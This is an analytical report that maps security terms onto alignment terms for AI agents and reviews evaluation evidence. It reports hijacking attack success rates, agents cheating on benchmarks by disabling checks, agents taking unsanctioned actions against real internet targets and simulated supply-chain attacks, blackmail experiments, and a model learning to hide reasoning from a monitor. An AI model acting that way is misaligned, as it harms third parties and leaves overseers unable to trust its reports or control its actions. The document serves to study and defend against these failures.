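A security term is a true synonym for an alignment term if it describes the same behaviour and the same cause. The clearest example is specification gaming, which the agencies define much as researchers do. Researchers also use the term reward hacking, usually for a model that exploits a flaw in the score its developers train it on. Specification gaming is the broader term, and it suits the agencies' readers, most of whom will never train a model.

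A security term that is narrower than its alignment counterpart may describe the symptom but not the cause. Corrigibility, for example, is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. The nearest security terms describe a mechanism for stopping the system, but not its willingness to be stopped. The table lists the pairs of terms that the official texts support.

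| Alignment term | Security wording | Source | What the change adds or drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | "Specification gaming" | Australian Signals Directorate; NIST, 2026 request | Synonym. Adds the harm to security. |
| Misalignment | "Goal misalignment"; "misaligned objectives" | Australian Signals Directorate; NIST, 2026 request | Near-synonym. NIST adds a test of harm and drops MIRI's reference to human values. |
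| Goal drift | "Goal drift" | Australian Signals Directorate | Synonym. Adds an approved baseline for comparison. |
| Scheming (secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate) | "Strategic deception" | Australian Signals Directorate | Slightly narrower. Keeps the hidden intentions but says little about what the agent is trying to achieve. |
| Corrigibility | "Fail-safe" defaults and interruption; means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system | Australian Signals Directorate; NIST, 2024 profile | Narrower. Adds a mechanism that people can test and drops the agent's willingness to accept correction. |
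| Power-seeking (acquiring resources or influence beyond what the task needs) | A ban on agents "modifying their own privileges" | Australian Signals Directorate | Narrower. Adds an enforceable rule and drops both the motive and any power that doesn't come from permissions. |

"Fail-safe" is an example of a narrower term that can leave out much of the problem. In engineering, a fail-safe device moves to a safe state when something breaks, as a lorry's brakes lock when they lose air pressure. The agencies apply the idea to agents by asking organisations to make them stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. This works only if the agent detects the uncertainty. The assistant that deleted the contracts to save space may have detected none, in which case this safeguard would not have stopped it.

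The table doesn't pair power-seeking with scope creep or with what the agencies call "privilege compromise". All three can leave an agent with more access than it needs, but the agencies attribute the excess to misconfiguration, overly broad entitlements and roles that an agent inherits by accident. In these cases the organisation gives the agent too much access, whereas a power-seeking agent tries to get more. The ban on agents changing their own privileges is a closer match for power-seeking, because it would be pointless if agents never tried to change them.

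The other pair of terms is "scheming" and "insider threat." Mallah compared misaligned agents to insiders, but the agencies use "insider threat" only for compromised agents, so a scheming agent that nobody has attacked would not count as one.

### Shared words with different meanings

The security and alignment fields both use the term "insider threat", but they mean different things by it. A shared term like this can do more damage than unfamiliar jargon, because neither group has a reason to look it up.

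"Principal" may be the most awkward term. Alignment researchers, like economists, use it for the person or organisation an agent acts for. In computer security, it means anything that a system can identify and give permissions to, including a program. The agencies advise developers to "construct each agent as a distinct principal", meaning that each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The office assistant is therefore a principal itself in the security sense, as well as having principals in the alignment sense. Suppose a company's rules tell the assistant to stay within its principal's authority. An alignment researcher would check what the employee may do, while a security engineer might check what the assistant's own account may do. If only the assistant's account can switch off the retention setting that protects the contracts, the researcher would conclude that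 the assistant may not switch it off, and the engineer would conclude that it may.

"Drift" has several meanings within the May guidance alone. The agencies recommend monitoring for goal drift, data drift, and drift in agents' identities and privileges. A company could buy a tool that detects changes in its data, record that it monitors for drift, and never examine the assistant's objectives. Even "alignment" is unreliable as a search term, because it can mean compliance. The agencies use it that way when they write of "alignment with governance standards", as does the 2024 profile when it tells organisations to align their use of AI with the law.

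"Rogue" varies most from text to text, and the differences affect which incidents a company would count:

- In the May guidance, rogue agents are compromised agents.
- In Singapore's addendum, rogue actions are unintended or harmful tasks, whether or not anyone attacked the agent.
- In OWASP's Top 10, rogue agents include misaligned ones.
- In press coverage of the American practices of October 2026, rogue agents are those that take significant uninstructed actions, which excludes hijacking.

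Suppose the contracts company loses three folders in a year. Its assistant deletes the first because of a hidden line in an email, the second because it misreads "old contract stuff", and the third because deletion is the quickest way to save space. Under the May guidance, only the first case, a hijacking, could count as the work of a rogue agent. Under the October definition, the hijacking is the only case that certainly doesn't count, and the third case is the strongest candidate. Singapore's definition clearly covers the misreading and could cover all three. If the company reported "one rogue incident", it could therefore mean the first folder under the May guidance and the third under the October definition.

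The same ambiguity affects buyers. A supplier that promises protection against rogue agents may be selling a tool that detects stolen credentials, which would do nothing about the shortcut. Contracts and incident reports would be clearer if they avoided the word "rogue" and stated whether anyone had attacked the agent.

### Measurable behaviour or the model's aims

The argument for translating alignment terms into security terms is that security terms come with someone responsible and something to measure. At the contracts company, the person who manages user accounts would hardly know where to begin if she were asked to watch for power-seeking, and nobody else is in charge of it. But she could block agents from changing their own privileges, log each attempt and compare how often two assistants tried over a month.

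The same is true of shutdown. NIST removed misalignment from the 2024 profile but kept an outcome under which organisations assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose results are "inconsistent with intended use". NIST links three of the four suggested actions to information security. The actions include setting criteria for deactivation and deciding whom to notify when a system meets them. An organisation that did all this would be better prepared for a misaligned agent, even if its staff didn't know the term "misalignment".

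Anthropic supports the argument about measurement. It told CAISI that NIST would struggle to build evaluations or standards without clear definitions. It also argued that there is no agreed way to measure improvements in agent security, and that regulated industries will need one before they can adopt agents. Anthropic sells agents to such industries, so it would benefit from such a measure, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

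A security term can also be extended to cover an alignment problem. Memory poisoning normally means that an attacker plants false information in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. Anthropic points out that an agent can cause the same failure itself by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as settled. The term is more useful here if it covers both cases. If the office assistant noted that contracts over a year old were disposable, a check of its stored notes could catch the error whether it came from a supplier's email or from the assistant's own reasoning.

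The objection is that translating alignment terms into security language can turn a question about what an agent is trying to do into one about what it can access. The account manager might find that the assistant never tried to change its privileges all year. That would be reassuring about its permissions, but her measure wouldn't record any influence the assistant gained without changing them, such as by persuading staff to forward documents or approve deletions they didn't understand.

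MIRI's comment refers to complex interactions within a system and its training data that can appear in unexpected ways as models grow. If so, a list of symptoms drawn from today's agents will become out of date, and an organisation that relies on it won't recognise new ones. Terms that describe access also can't distinguish good initiative from bad. As Anthropic observes, an agent is useful because it finds paths that the user did not spell out, and the same ability produces the harm. Two assistants may use the same delete permission, one to remove duplicate files and the other to remove signed contracts.

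Translating alignment terms into security language loses more for a model's developer than for a company that rents the model. The company can't change the model's aims, so terms about access cover most of what it can act on. The cause matters most to the developer, which can change those aims. CAISI's January 2026 wording suits both readers better than a purely translated term because it names misaligned objectives as a possible cause and defines the harm in terms that security teams already use.

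The two readers also depend on each other. If the contracts company treats the deletion only as an access problem, it will withdraw the delete permission, close the case, and have no particular reason to tell the developer. The developer may be supplying the same model to thousands of other companies whose drives are filling up.

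## Testing hijacked agents and testing agents left alone

A developer can test a model for harmful tendencies before supplying it to anyone by running it as an agent many times and counting what goes wrong. Government testers do this in two ways. In a hijacking test, they give the agent a legitimate task, plant a hostile instruction in something it will read, and count how often it obeys that instruction. In a test of model-initiated action, they plant no instruction and count the actions the agent takes that nobody authorized.

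### Four possible outcomes

The office assistant may or may not face an attacker, and may or may not do harm.

| | The assistant does harm | The assistant does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Obeys a hidden line in an email and deletes the contracts | Ignores the line and summarises the mail |
| No attacker | Deletes the contracts to free up space | Compresses old files to free up space |

A hijacking score covers only tests with an attacker, and a score for model-initiated action covers only tests without one. Suppose a tester gives an assistant 1,000 tasks with a hidden instruction and 1,000 without. It obeys the hidden instruction in 10 of the first set and destroys something important unprompted in 100 of the second. The hijacking score of 1% is accurate, but a buyer who sees only that score won't know about the 10% of tasks in which the assistant did damage unprompted. Another assistant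 could score 10% for hijacking and 1% for unprompted damage.

A hijacking test can also miss unprompted harm that happens during the test. CAISI counts an agent as hijacked only if it completes the planted task, so an assistant that ignored the hidden line and then deleted the contracts to save space would pass.

The two scores might still be related, since a model that keeps closely to its principals' wishes could do well on both tests. But training a model to distrust instructions in emails gives little reason to expect good scores on both, because an assistant freeing up space at an employee's request has no such instruction to distrust.

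### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows how much an agent's score depends on the attacks used to test it. It reports experiments with AgentDojo, the set of test tasks that researchers later used to evaluate CaMeL. AgentDojo simulates four settings: a workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

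The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% mostly reflected its resistance to attacks that were already public.

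CAISI also tried each attack 25 times for five planted tasks and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. This raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, nearly every attack would have worked at least once, so some attacks must have had a very small chance or none. A small chance still matters if an attacker can keep trying, because an attack that works 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 25 independent attempts.

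CAISI also warns against relying on the average across the five tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom. A model that resisted only the email task would have the same average as one that resisted only the ransom task.

### A quarter of a million attempts

A public competition later tested 13 newer models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited people to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants, while Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports more than 272,000 attacks by 464 participants. The resulting paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has co-authors from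 CAISI, AISI, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

Participants hijacked every model at least once, but they made roughly 20,000 attempts per model, and even a very robust model might fail once in that many. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI reports that some models fell to far more attacks than others, and that the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way round. A tester could therefore save effort by developing attacks on the most robust model available.

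Testing a model in a simulated office can still miss flaws in the software around it. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had already released. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two conventional security flaws that at first looked impossible to exploit. When CAISI combined them with a hijacking attack, the combined attack worked about half the time.

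### Agents that cheat in tests

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported for CAISI that a search of its old test logs had found agents cheating with no attacker involved. Cheating here means solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it. Some agents had looked up the answers. Others had engaged in specification gaming, satisfying the automatic scoring without doing what the task was for.

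Agents cheated in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, they found newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs and disabled checks in at least 0.2%. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use. These figures count only successful cheating that CAISI detected.

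CAISI treated such cheating mainly as a measurement problem. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent defeats the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule and could not have known better. CAISI calls a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions "a separate and important issue" but does not discuss it further. CAISI had recently counted examples of specification gaming when it named the behavior as a security risk in its January 2026 request.

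AISI treats the same behaviour as a question of trust. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least sometimes without being prompted. AISI counts attempts and CAISI counts successes, so their rates aren't comparable.

Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability in AISI's tests, and AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter more. CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The researchers made those tasks impossible on purpose, so greater capability could not reduce cheating by letting a model finish a task honestly.

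AISI also asked models whether they had done anything suspicious. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. These findings support the six agencies' advice to compare agents' reports with system logs.

### Ten runs in 122

Most of this cheating took place inside the testers' own systems, but in late July 2026, agents in a hacking exercise acted against outsiders. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm.

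Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%. If the runs were independent and had the same underlying risk, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15%. But the models differed greatly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Plausible range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
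| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | About 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | About 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials from earlier runs. A run that went wrong could therefore make the next more likely to go wrong. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent.

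The shared messages also make the two kinds of test harder to tell apart. AISI planted no hostile instruction, but some agents read instructions that another agent had left, much as the office assistant reads a stranger's email. An agent that acts on such a message has not been left entirely alone. The messages can't explain how the behaviour began, though, because the first agent had none to read.

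The task may have encouraged agents to take unsanctioned action. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes an AISI prompt that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. AISI accepts that its design contributed, but it also saw such action in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended. It says it cannot yet tell how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

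### What a clean record shows

The five other models did nothing unsanctioned in 44 runs, but this doesn't show that their risk is zero. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

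For 44 runs, that is about 7%, averaged across five models. If each model had an equal share of the runs, about nine, the same calculation would allow a rate of up to roughly 30% for any one of them, which is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5.

Under this rule, if a company tests its assistant 100 times and sees no bad outcomes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At 500 tasks a day, that could mean 15 bad outcomes daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a bad outcome, all resembling the assistant's real work. Automation makes it possible to run that many trials, but the company would struggle to write 30,000 realistic situations.

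In hijacking tests, the success rate of the best attack matters more than the average over all attacks, because an attacker can look for one message that works and send it again. Without an attacker, the average over situations matters more, weighted by how often the agent meets each one. But testers often choose unusually difficult situations to make rare behaviour visible, so neither score measures the chance that an agent will do harm on an ordinary day.

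### GPT-6 Astra and the wrong targets

AISI ran its next published test of this behaviour in a simulation, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's programs rely on.

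AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI had also first given the model a summary of failed attempts. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to a configuration the public can't use, in a situation that already made a shortcut attractive.

If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Assuming 48 runs each, the 95% interval is about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and a direct comparison shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, because zero attacks by GPT-5.5 in 48 runs would be consistent with a true rate of about 6%, the rate AISI measured for Sol.

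By contrast, Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond an authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model can improve on average and still do worse in one kind of situation.

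Whether a test resembles the model's training also matters. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", a warning that fairly applies to its own 0% result.

### Who sanctioned what

A hijacking test is easy to score because the tester wrote the forbidden instruction and can check whether the agent followed it. In a test without an attacker, the tester has to define what the agent is allowed to do, and the number of violations found depends on that definition.

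In its July test, AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. As OpenAI points out, the task prompt named several systems as out of scope, but AISI did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the open internet. Some of the 19 actions might therefore not have broken an explicit rule. AISI counted them because they were outside the test's intended scope and targeted real people. That seems right, since few employers would think they need to tell a new employee not to deceive strangers. Willison (2026) instead held AISI responsible, writing that it had accidentally attacked other companies.

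The September test dealt with part of this objection. AISI reworded the task to explicitly limit the agents to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so an unclear boundary cannot explain all of its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which makes the scoring harder. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If the office assistant emails an employee to ask whether it may delete the contracts folder, gets an out-of-office reply and goes ahead, the deletion is still unsanctioned. But asking at least gives a person the chance to refuse, and a score that counts only completed attacks doesn't reflect that.

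CAISI had the same problem in reverse with CVE-Bench. Its old instructions told agents not to look up extra details of the vulnerability, but didn't tell them they had to use that vulnerability to bring the server down. An agent that crashed the server another way got the stated result without breaking a stated rule. CAISI has since added the requirement to the prompt, so an agent that now crashes the server another way would be better evidence of a tendency to ignore rules.

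### Models that recognise a test

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result, because the model may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings were not real. A model might behave better because it expects to be evaluated, or worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real, but that doesn't establish how Astra would behave in a hacking exercise.

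A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed after the summer, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An attack by a model that believes it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it would knowingly attack a real company. AISI says the evidence is mixed on what the agents believed in its own July incident.

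AISI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. One set tests whether a model working as an assistant in an AI laboratory sabotages safety research. AISI ran an updated version on pre-release copies of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, using tasks that did not prompt them to sabotage anything. In another test, AISI started the model partway through an attempt at sabotage to see whether it would continue.

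To make such tests realistic, AISI built software that imitates the conditions in which people use the models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the resulting records from real ones. This result is promising but may not last, because a later model may notice details that current models miss. Even a model that cannot reliably tell tests from real work could behave differently when it suspects a test.

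Hijacking tests can also give misleading results. AgentDojo is public, so a developer could train a model on its scenarios, deliberately or not. The model might then resist the familiar attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones.

### Neither test is a standard yet

As of December 2026, no published security standard appears to require either kind of test. In its January request, CAISI was still asking industry how to measure agent security, MeriTalk reported. The six agencies' May guidance recommends testing whether agents can evade their controls, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test or set a pass mark.

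Hijacking tests are closer to becoming a standard than tests of agents left alone. *AgentDojo* is available in the public library Inspect Evals, including CAISI's additions, so different laboratories can run the same tasks and compare results. The tester also knows which planted task counts as a failure. But a standard could fix a list of attacks that soon goes out of date. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests suggests a useful standard would have to require new attacks written for each model, which would cost more and make results harder to compare.

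Evaluators first need to agree on how to run tests without an attacker. CAISI suggests stating the rules clearly, reviewing the record of each run and limiting internet access, but calls these practices preliminary. In October, AISI published its view on which technical practices AI developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry to develop them.

After the July incident, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its newest hacking test with the internet off. A setup error still gave the models more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended. A standard for such tests would therefore need to cover how the tester sets up the test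 as well as how the agent behaves.

Even a well-run test before release can miss behaviour that takes time to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. It argues for gradual deployment and continuous monitoring alongside tests. A company that uses an office assistant can deploy it gradually and monitor it without knowing how to build an alignment test.

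## Whether safeguards that ignore the cause make misalignment irrelevant

A company can limit the damage an AI agent does without knowing what caused it. If the office assistant has no way to delete signed contracts, the contracts are safe whether it follows a hidden instruction, misreads a request or takes a bad shortcut. This restriction is a cause-agnostic safeguard, one that limits or reveals a harmful action whatever its cause. If such safeguards work well enough, standards writers may not need to decide whether models are misaligned.

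### The case for ignoring the cause

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Restricted permissions, isolation, logging, human approval and rollback (restoring an earlier state) limit harm whether an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims caused it.
2. A standard prescribes safeguards, not diagnoses.
3. Standards writers therefore don't need to settle whether models are misaligned.

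Ignoring the cause would avoid a great deal of argument. Two committee members who disagree about whether a model can have aims can still agree that an assistant that only summarises mail shouldn't be able to delete files. Ignoring the cause also suits companies, which often can't find out why an agent did something and can use the same backup after an attack or an accident.

Security engineers have long used a similar practice, known as assuming breach. They design a system as if an intruder were already inside, and ask how far the intruder could get. Anthropic applied this reasoning to agents in its reply to CAISI, arguing that companies too often ask whether someone can compromise a model, when it is more productive to ask how much damage would follow. The damage depends mostly on the software and environment around the model. A model that obeys a hostile email does little harm in a sandbox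 with few tools, but it can do a lot with broad access to files and stored passwords.

Other replies called for a deterministic enforcement layer, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each action against fixed rules. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply from the AI search company Perplexity, describes code that blocks prohibited actions "regardless of what the LLM produces". Its examples include lists of permitted tools, checks on the details of a tool call, and limits on how often an agent may delete files or move money. A limit of 20 deletions an hour, for instance, would apply whatever the agent's reason for deleting. The paper calls for at least one layer whose decisions don't rely on a language model.

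According to Wallsten and Lam, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike took the same position, and the replies rejected a model's own refusal as a sufficient control. There is good evidence that refusal is not enough. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a reply from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites a study of 12 defences whose originally reported attack success rates were near zero. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

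However, that evidence is about attackers, and the respondents wanted the layer mainly as a defence against hijacking, though Li and colleagues point out that model errors or faulty configuration can also compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability without an adversary. But someone can want a safeguard that works whatever the cause and still think the cause matters. Hayum and colleagues, for example, favour checks by deterministic code and still call alignment essential. The replies therefore support the first premise better than they support the conclusion.

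### Harm inside the permissions

A limit on access can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it has. The company's employee was entitled to delete the contracts, so even tying each of the assistant's actions to her authority would not have saved them. *Security considerations for artificial intelligence agents*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues more generally that access control and confinement leave a risk that organisations can only address while the agent is running.

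Security departments have always tolerated some of this risk from people. Li and colleagues explain that ordinary computer users have enough access to do serious damage, and that designers accept this because most users act in good faith, many wrongdoers fear being caught, and people act fairly slowly. Agents are faster than people and harder to deter, so permissions that were safe enough for an employee may be too broad for her AI agent.

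One reply is that the company can grant the agent fewer permissions. Anthropic suggests limiting what an agent can do within each tool, as well as which tools it can use. An agent that reads email may not need access to every message, and an agent that makes payments may not need to be able to pay every recipient. Such limits would remove some harmful actions from the agent's permissions. But Anthropic accepts that a general-purpose assistant needs broad access by design, so these limits work best for agents with narrow jobs.

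Rollback and approval also help, because they work even on actions the agent is permitted to take. If the company has a backup, it can restore the contracts without knowing why they disappeared. Hayum and colleagues treat draft emails and pending code changes as lower risk because someone can withdraw them before they take effect. But a backup can't undo a disclosure, such as an agent telling a colleague a salary it worked out from files it was allowed to open, so the company has to stop disclosures before they happen.

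A deterministic rule can do this only if someone can write it down, which is especially hard for text. Hayum and colleagues note that a corrupted summary may not break any rule that software can check, and they recommend human review in such cases.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a design that in effect allows for this limit. It places a checkpoint between agents and the company's systems, where the agents can't alter the rules. Deterministic code handles requests covered by unambiguous policies, while a slower "semantic" evaluation interprets requests whose security depends on context, intent or purpose. Companies now use language models for this sort of interpretation, so the hardest cases may go to a reviewer that has some of the agent's weaknesses.

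The objection is therefore right about permissions, but it doesn't defeat the whole argument, because safeguards that ignore the cause can still address harm within an agent's permissions when the harm is reversible or someone has anticipated it.

### Accidents and repeated successes

The cause of a failure also affects how often it will recur. Suppose the assistant's drive fills up once a week, and each time there is a 1% chance that the assistant gets past the company's safeguards and deletes something important. If each failure is an independent accident, the company should expect about 0.5 failures a year.

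Now suppose the assistant is looking for a way past the safeguards. It has the same 1% chance of finding one each week, but once it has found one, it uses it every week. The chance of at least one failure during the year is still about 41%, but the expected number of failures rises to about 12. A company that knew only the 1% figure, perhaps from testing a fresh copy of the assistant, could not tell which of the two cases it faced.

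An agent doesn't need to be especially cunning to behave this way. Anthropic mentions that many agents keep notes between tasks, including on approaches that worked. If switching off the retention setting once solved the storage problem, the assistant may record it as a useful method.

Accidents and goal-directed failures don't always differ this clearly, though. An assistant can also save an honest misunderstanding in its notes and repeat it. And failures without an attacker can be erratic. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, another reply to CAISI, reports that the same agent often produces different outcomes when it repeats a task under identical conditions, so a shortcut that the assistant takes on Monday may not appear on Tuesday.

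Defenders of the cause-agnostic argument can reply that standards should plan for the worse pattern. Attackers also repeat whatever works, so a safeguard designed for them should already account for repetition. Li and colleagues suggest limiting the total risk an agent may accumulate as well as judging each action separately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. If the company noticed the first deletion and such a rule took effect, the expected number of failures would fall from 12 to less than one, whatever the cause.

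This reply works well for designing safeguards but less well for deciding how much to rely on them, because a safeguard's miss rate in one test doesn't reliably predict how it will perform against an agent that keeps looking for gaps. The automatic restriction also depends on someone or something noticing the first failure. A missing folder is easy to notice, but an agent that reads files it doesn't need may leave nothing that looks wrong.

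### Two safeguards with the same blind spot

Companies often deal with imperfect safeguards by using more than one. Suppose two safeguards each miss a harmful action 1 time in 100. Both will miss the same action only 1 time in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but this can happen far more often if the misses have a common cause.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect. It divides each safeguard's failures into those it has on its own and those that come from a cause it shares with the other safeguard. The shared fraction is called β (beta). If each safeguard misses with probability *p*, the probability that both miss is approximately:

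β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers a shared cause that defeats both safeguards at once, and the second covers two separate misses that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.2, the calculation is:

0.2 × 0.01 + (0.8 × 0.01)² = 0.002 + 0.000064 = 0.002064

That is about 1 in 485. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, the company would expect about 21 to get past both safeguards, 20 of them because of the shared cause. If the misses were independent, it would expect only 1. The 20% is assumed for illustration, not measured from any real agent and reviewer. But even if only 1% of misses had a shared cause, the chance that both safeguards miss a harmful action would roughly double, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

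Adding a third safeguard with the same blind spot hardly helps. If the shared cause defeats all three, about 1 in 500 harmful actions still gets through, whereas three independent safeguards would miss only 1 in a million. The company would do better to replace one of the existing safeguards with one that fails for different reasons.

This matters for agents because some of the recommended safeguards are themselves AI models. For example, the Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve actions with high stakes. If those agents are copies of one model with a shared flaw, three approvals may give little more protection than one.

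The cause also affects the size of β. Suppose the office assistant has an AI reviewer that runs on the same model but never sees incoming mail. A hidden line in a supplier's email might fool the assistant but not the reviewer, so they would share few misses. But if both were trained to treat deleting the largest folder as a reasonable way to free up space, they could make the same error nearly every time. A tester who measured the pair only against hostile emails would see few shared misses and greatly overestimate the protection against wrongly deleting the folder.

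The best reply to this objection is to use different kinds of safeguard, as Anthropic recommends, rather than more of one kind. This variety is the main reason to use the deterministic layer. A rule that blocks the deletion of contracts doesn't share the assistant's training, so the assistant's reasoning can't change what it blocks.

However, ordinary code and people can also share blind spots with an agent or with each other. If the same manager wrote the list of protected folders for both the access rules and the backup system, and forgot the contracts, neither will protect them. Human approval has a similar weakness when the reviewer relies on the agent's account of its actions. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that carries out 50 actions and presents three for approval, which they call an illusion of oversight. Approval is a separate check only if software other than the agent shows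 the reviewer the planned command and the files it would affect.

A standard can therefore require independent safeguards without taking a position on misalignment. But to judge whether two safeguards are independent, the people applying the standard have to consider what could make both fail. One possible cause is a disposition that two models both acquired in training.

### Containing a failure and repairing it

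After an incident, a company can suspend the assistant, preserve its logs and restore the files without knowing what went wrong. Deciding whether to switch the assistant back on is harder, because the right fix depends on the cause. A better input filter may solve the problem if a supplier's email hijacked the assistant, but it won't help if the assistant chose to delete the folder by itself.

The agencies recommend being able to return a system to an earlier version that behaved well. Whether this works depends more on the cause of the problem than restoring files does. It should work if the trouble began with an update or a false entry in the agent's notes. It won't help if the assistant has always tended to delete large folders when the drive is full and the drive had never filled up before, because the earlier version has the same tendency.

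The company can look for the cause by repeating the task without the supplier's email and seeing whether the assistant still deletes the folder. One repeat isn't enough, because agents behave inconsistently. If the assistant would delete the folder in 30% of runs with or without the email, a single repeat would still end without a deletion 70% of the time. That could wrongly convince the company that the email was to blame. Ten repeats in a row without a deletion would happen only about 3% of the time.

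Even a developer that finds the cause may struggle to fix it. Hayum and colleagues contrast agents with traditional software, in which a programmer can find the faulty lines, replace them and test the result. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters. Its developer can retrain it, but can't easily confirm that the problem has gone or that the fix holds in other situations.

The wrong fix can make misbehaviour harder to detect. Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which developers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" a monitor found in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving and learned to hide those thoughts. This mistake would also weaken one of the safeguards in the original argument, because the logs would contain less of the model's actual reasoning.

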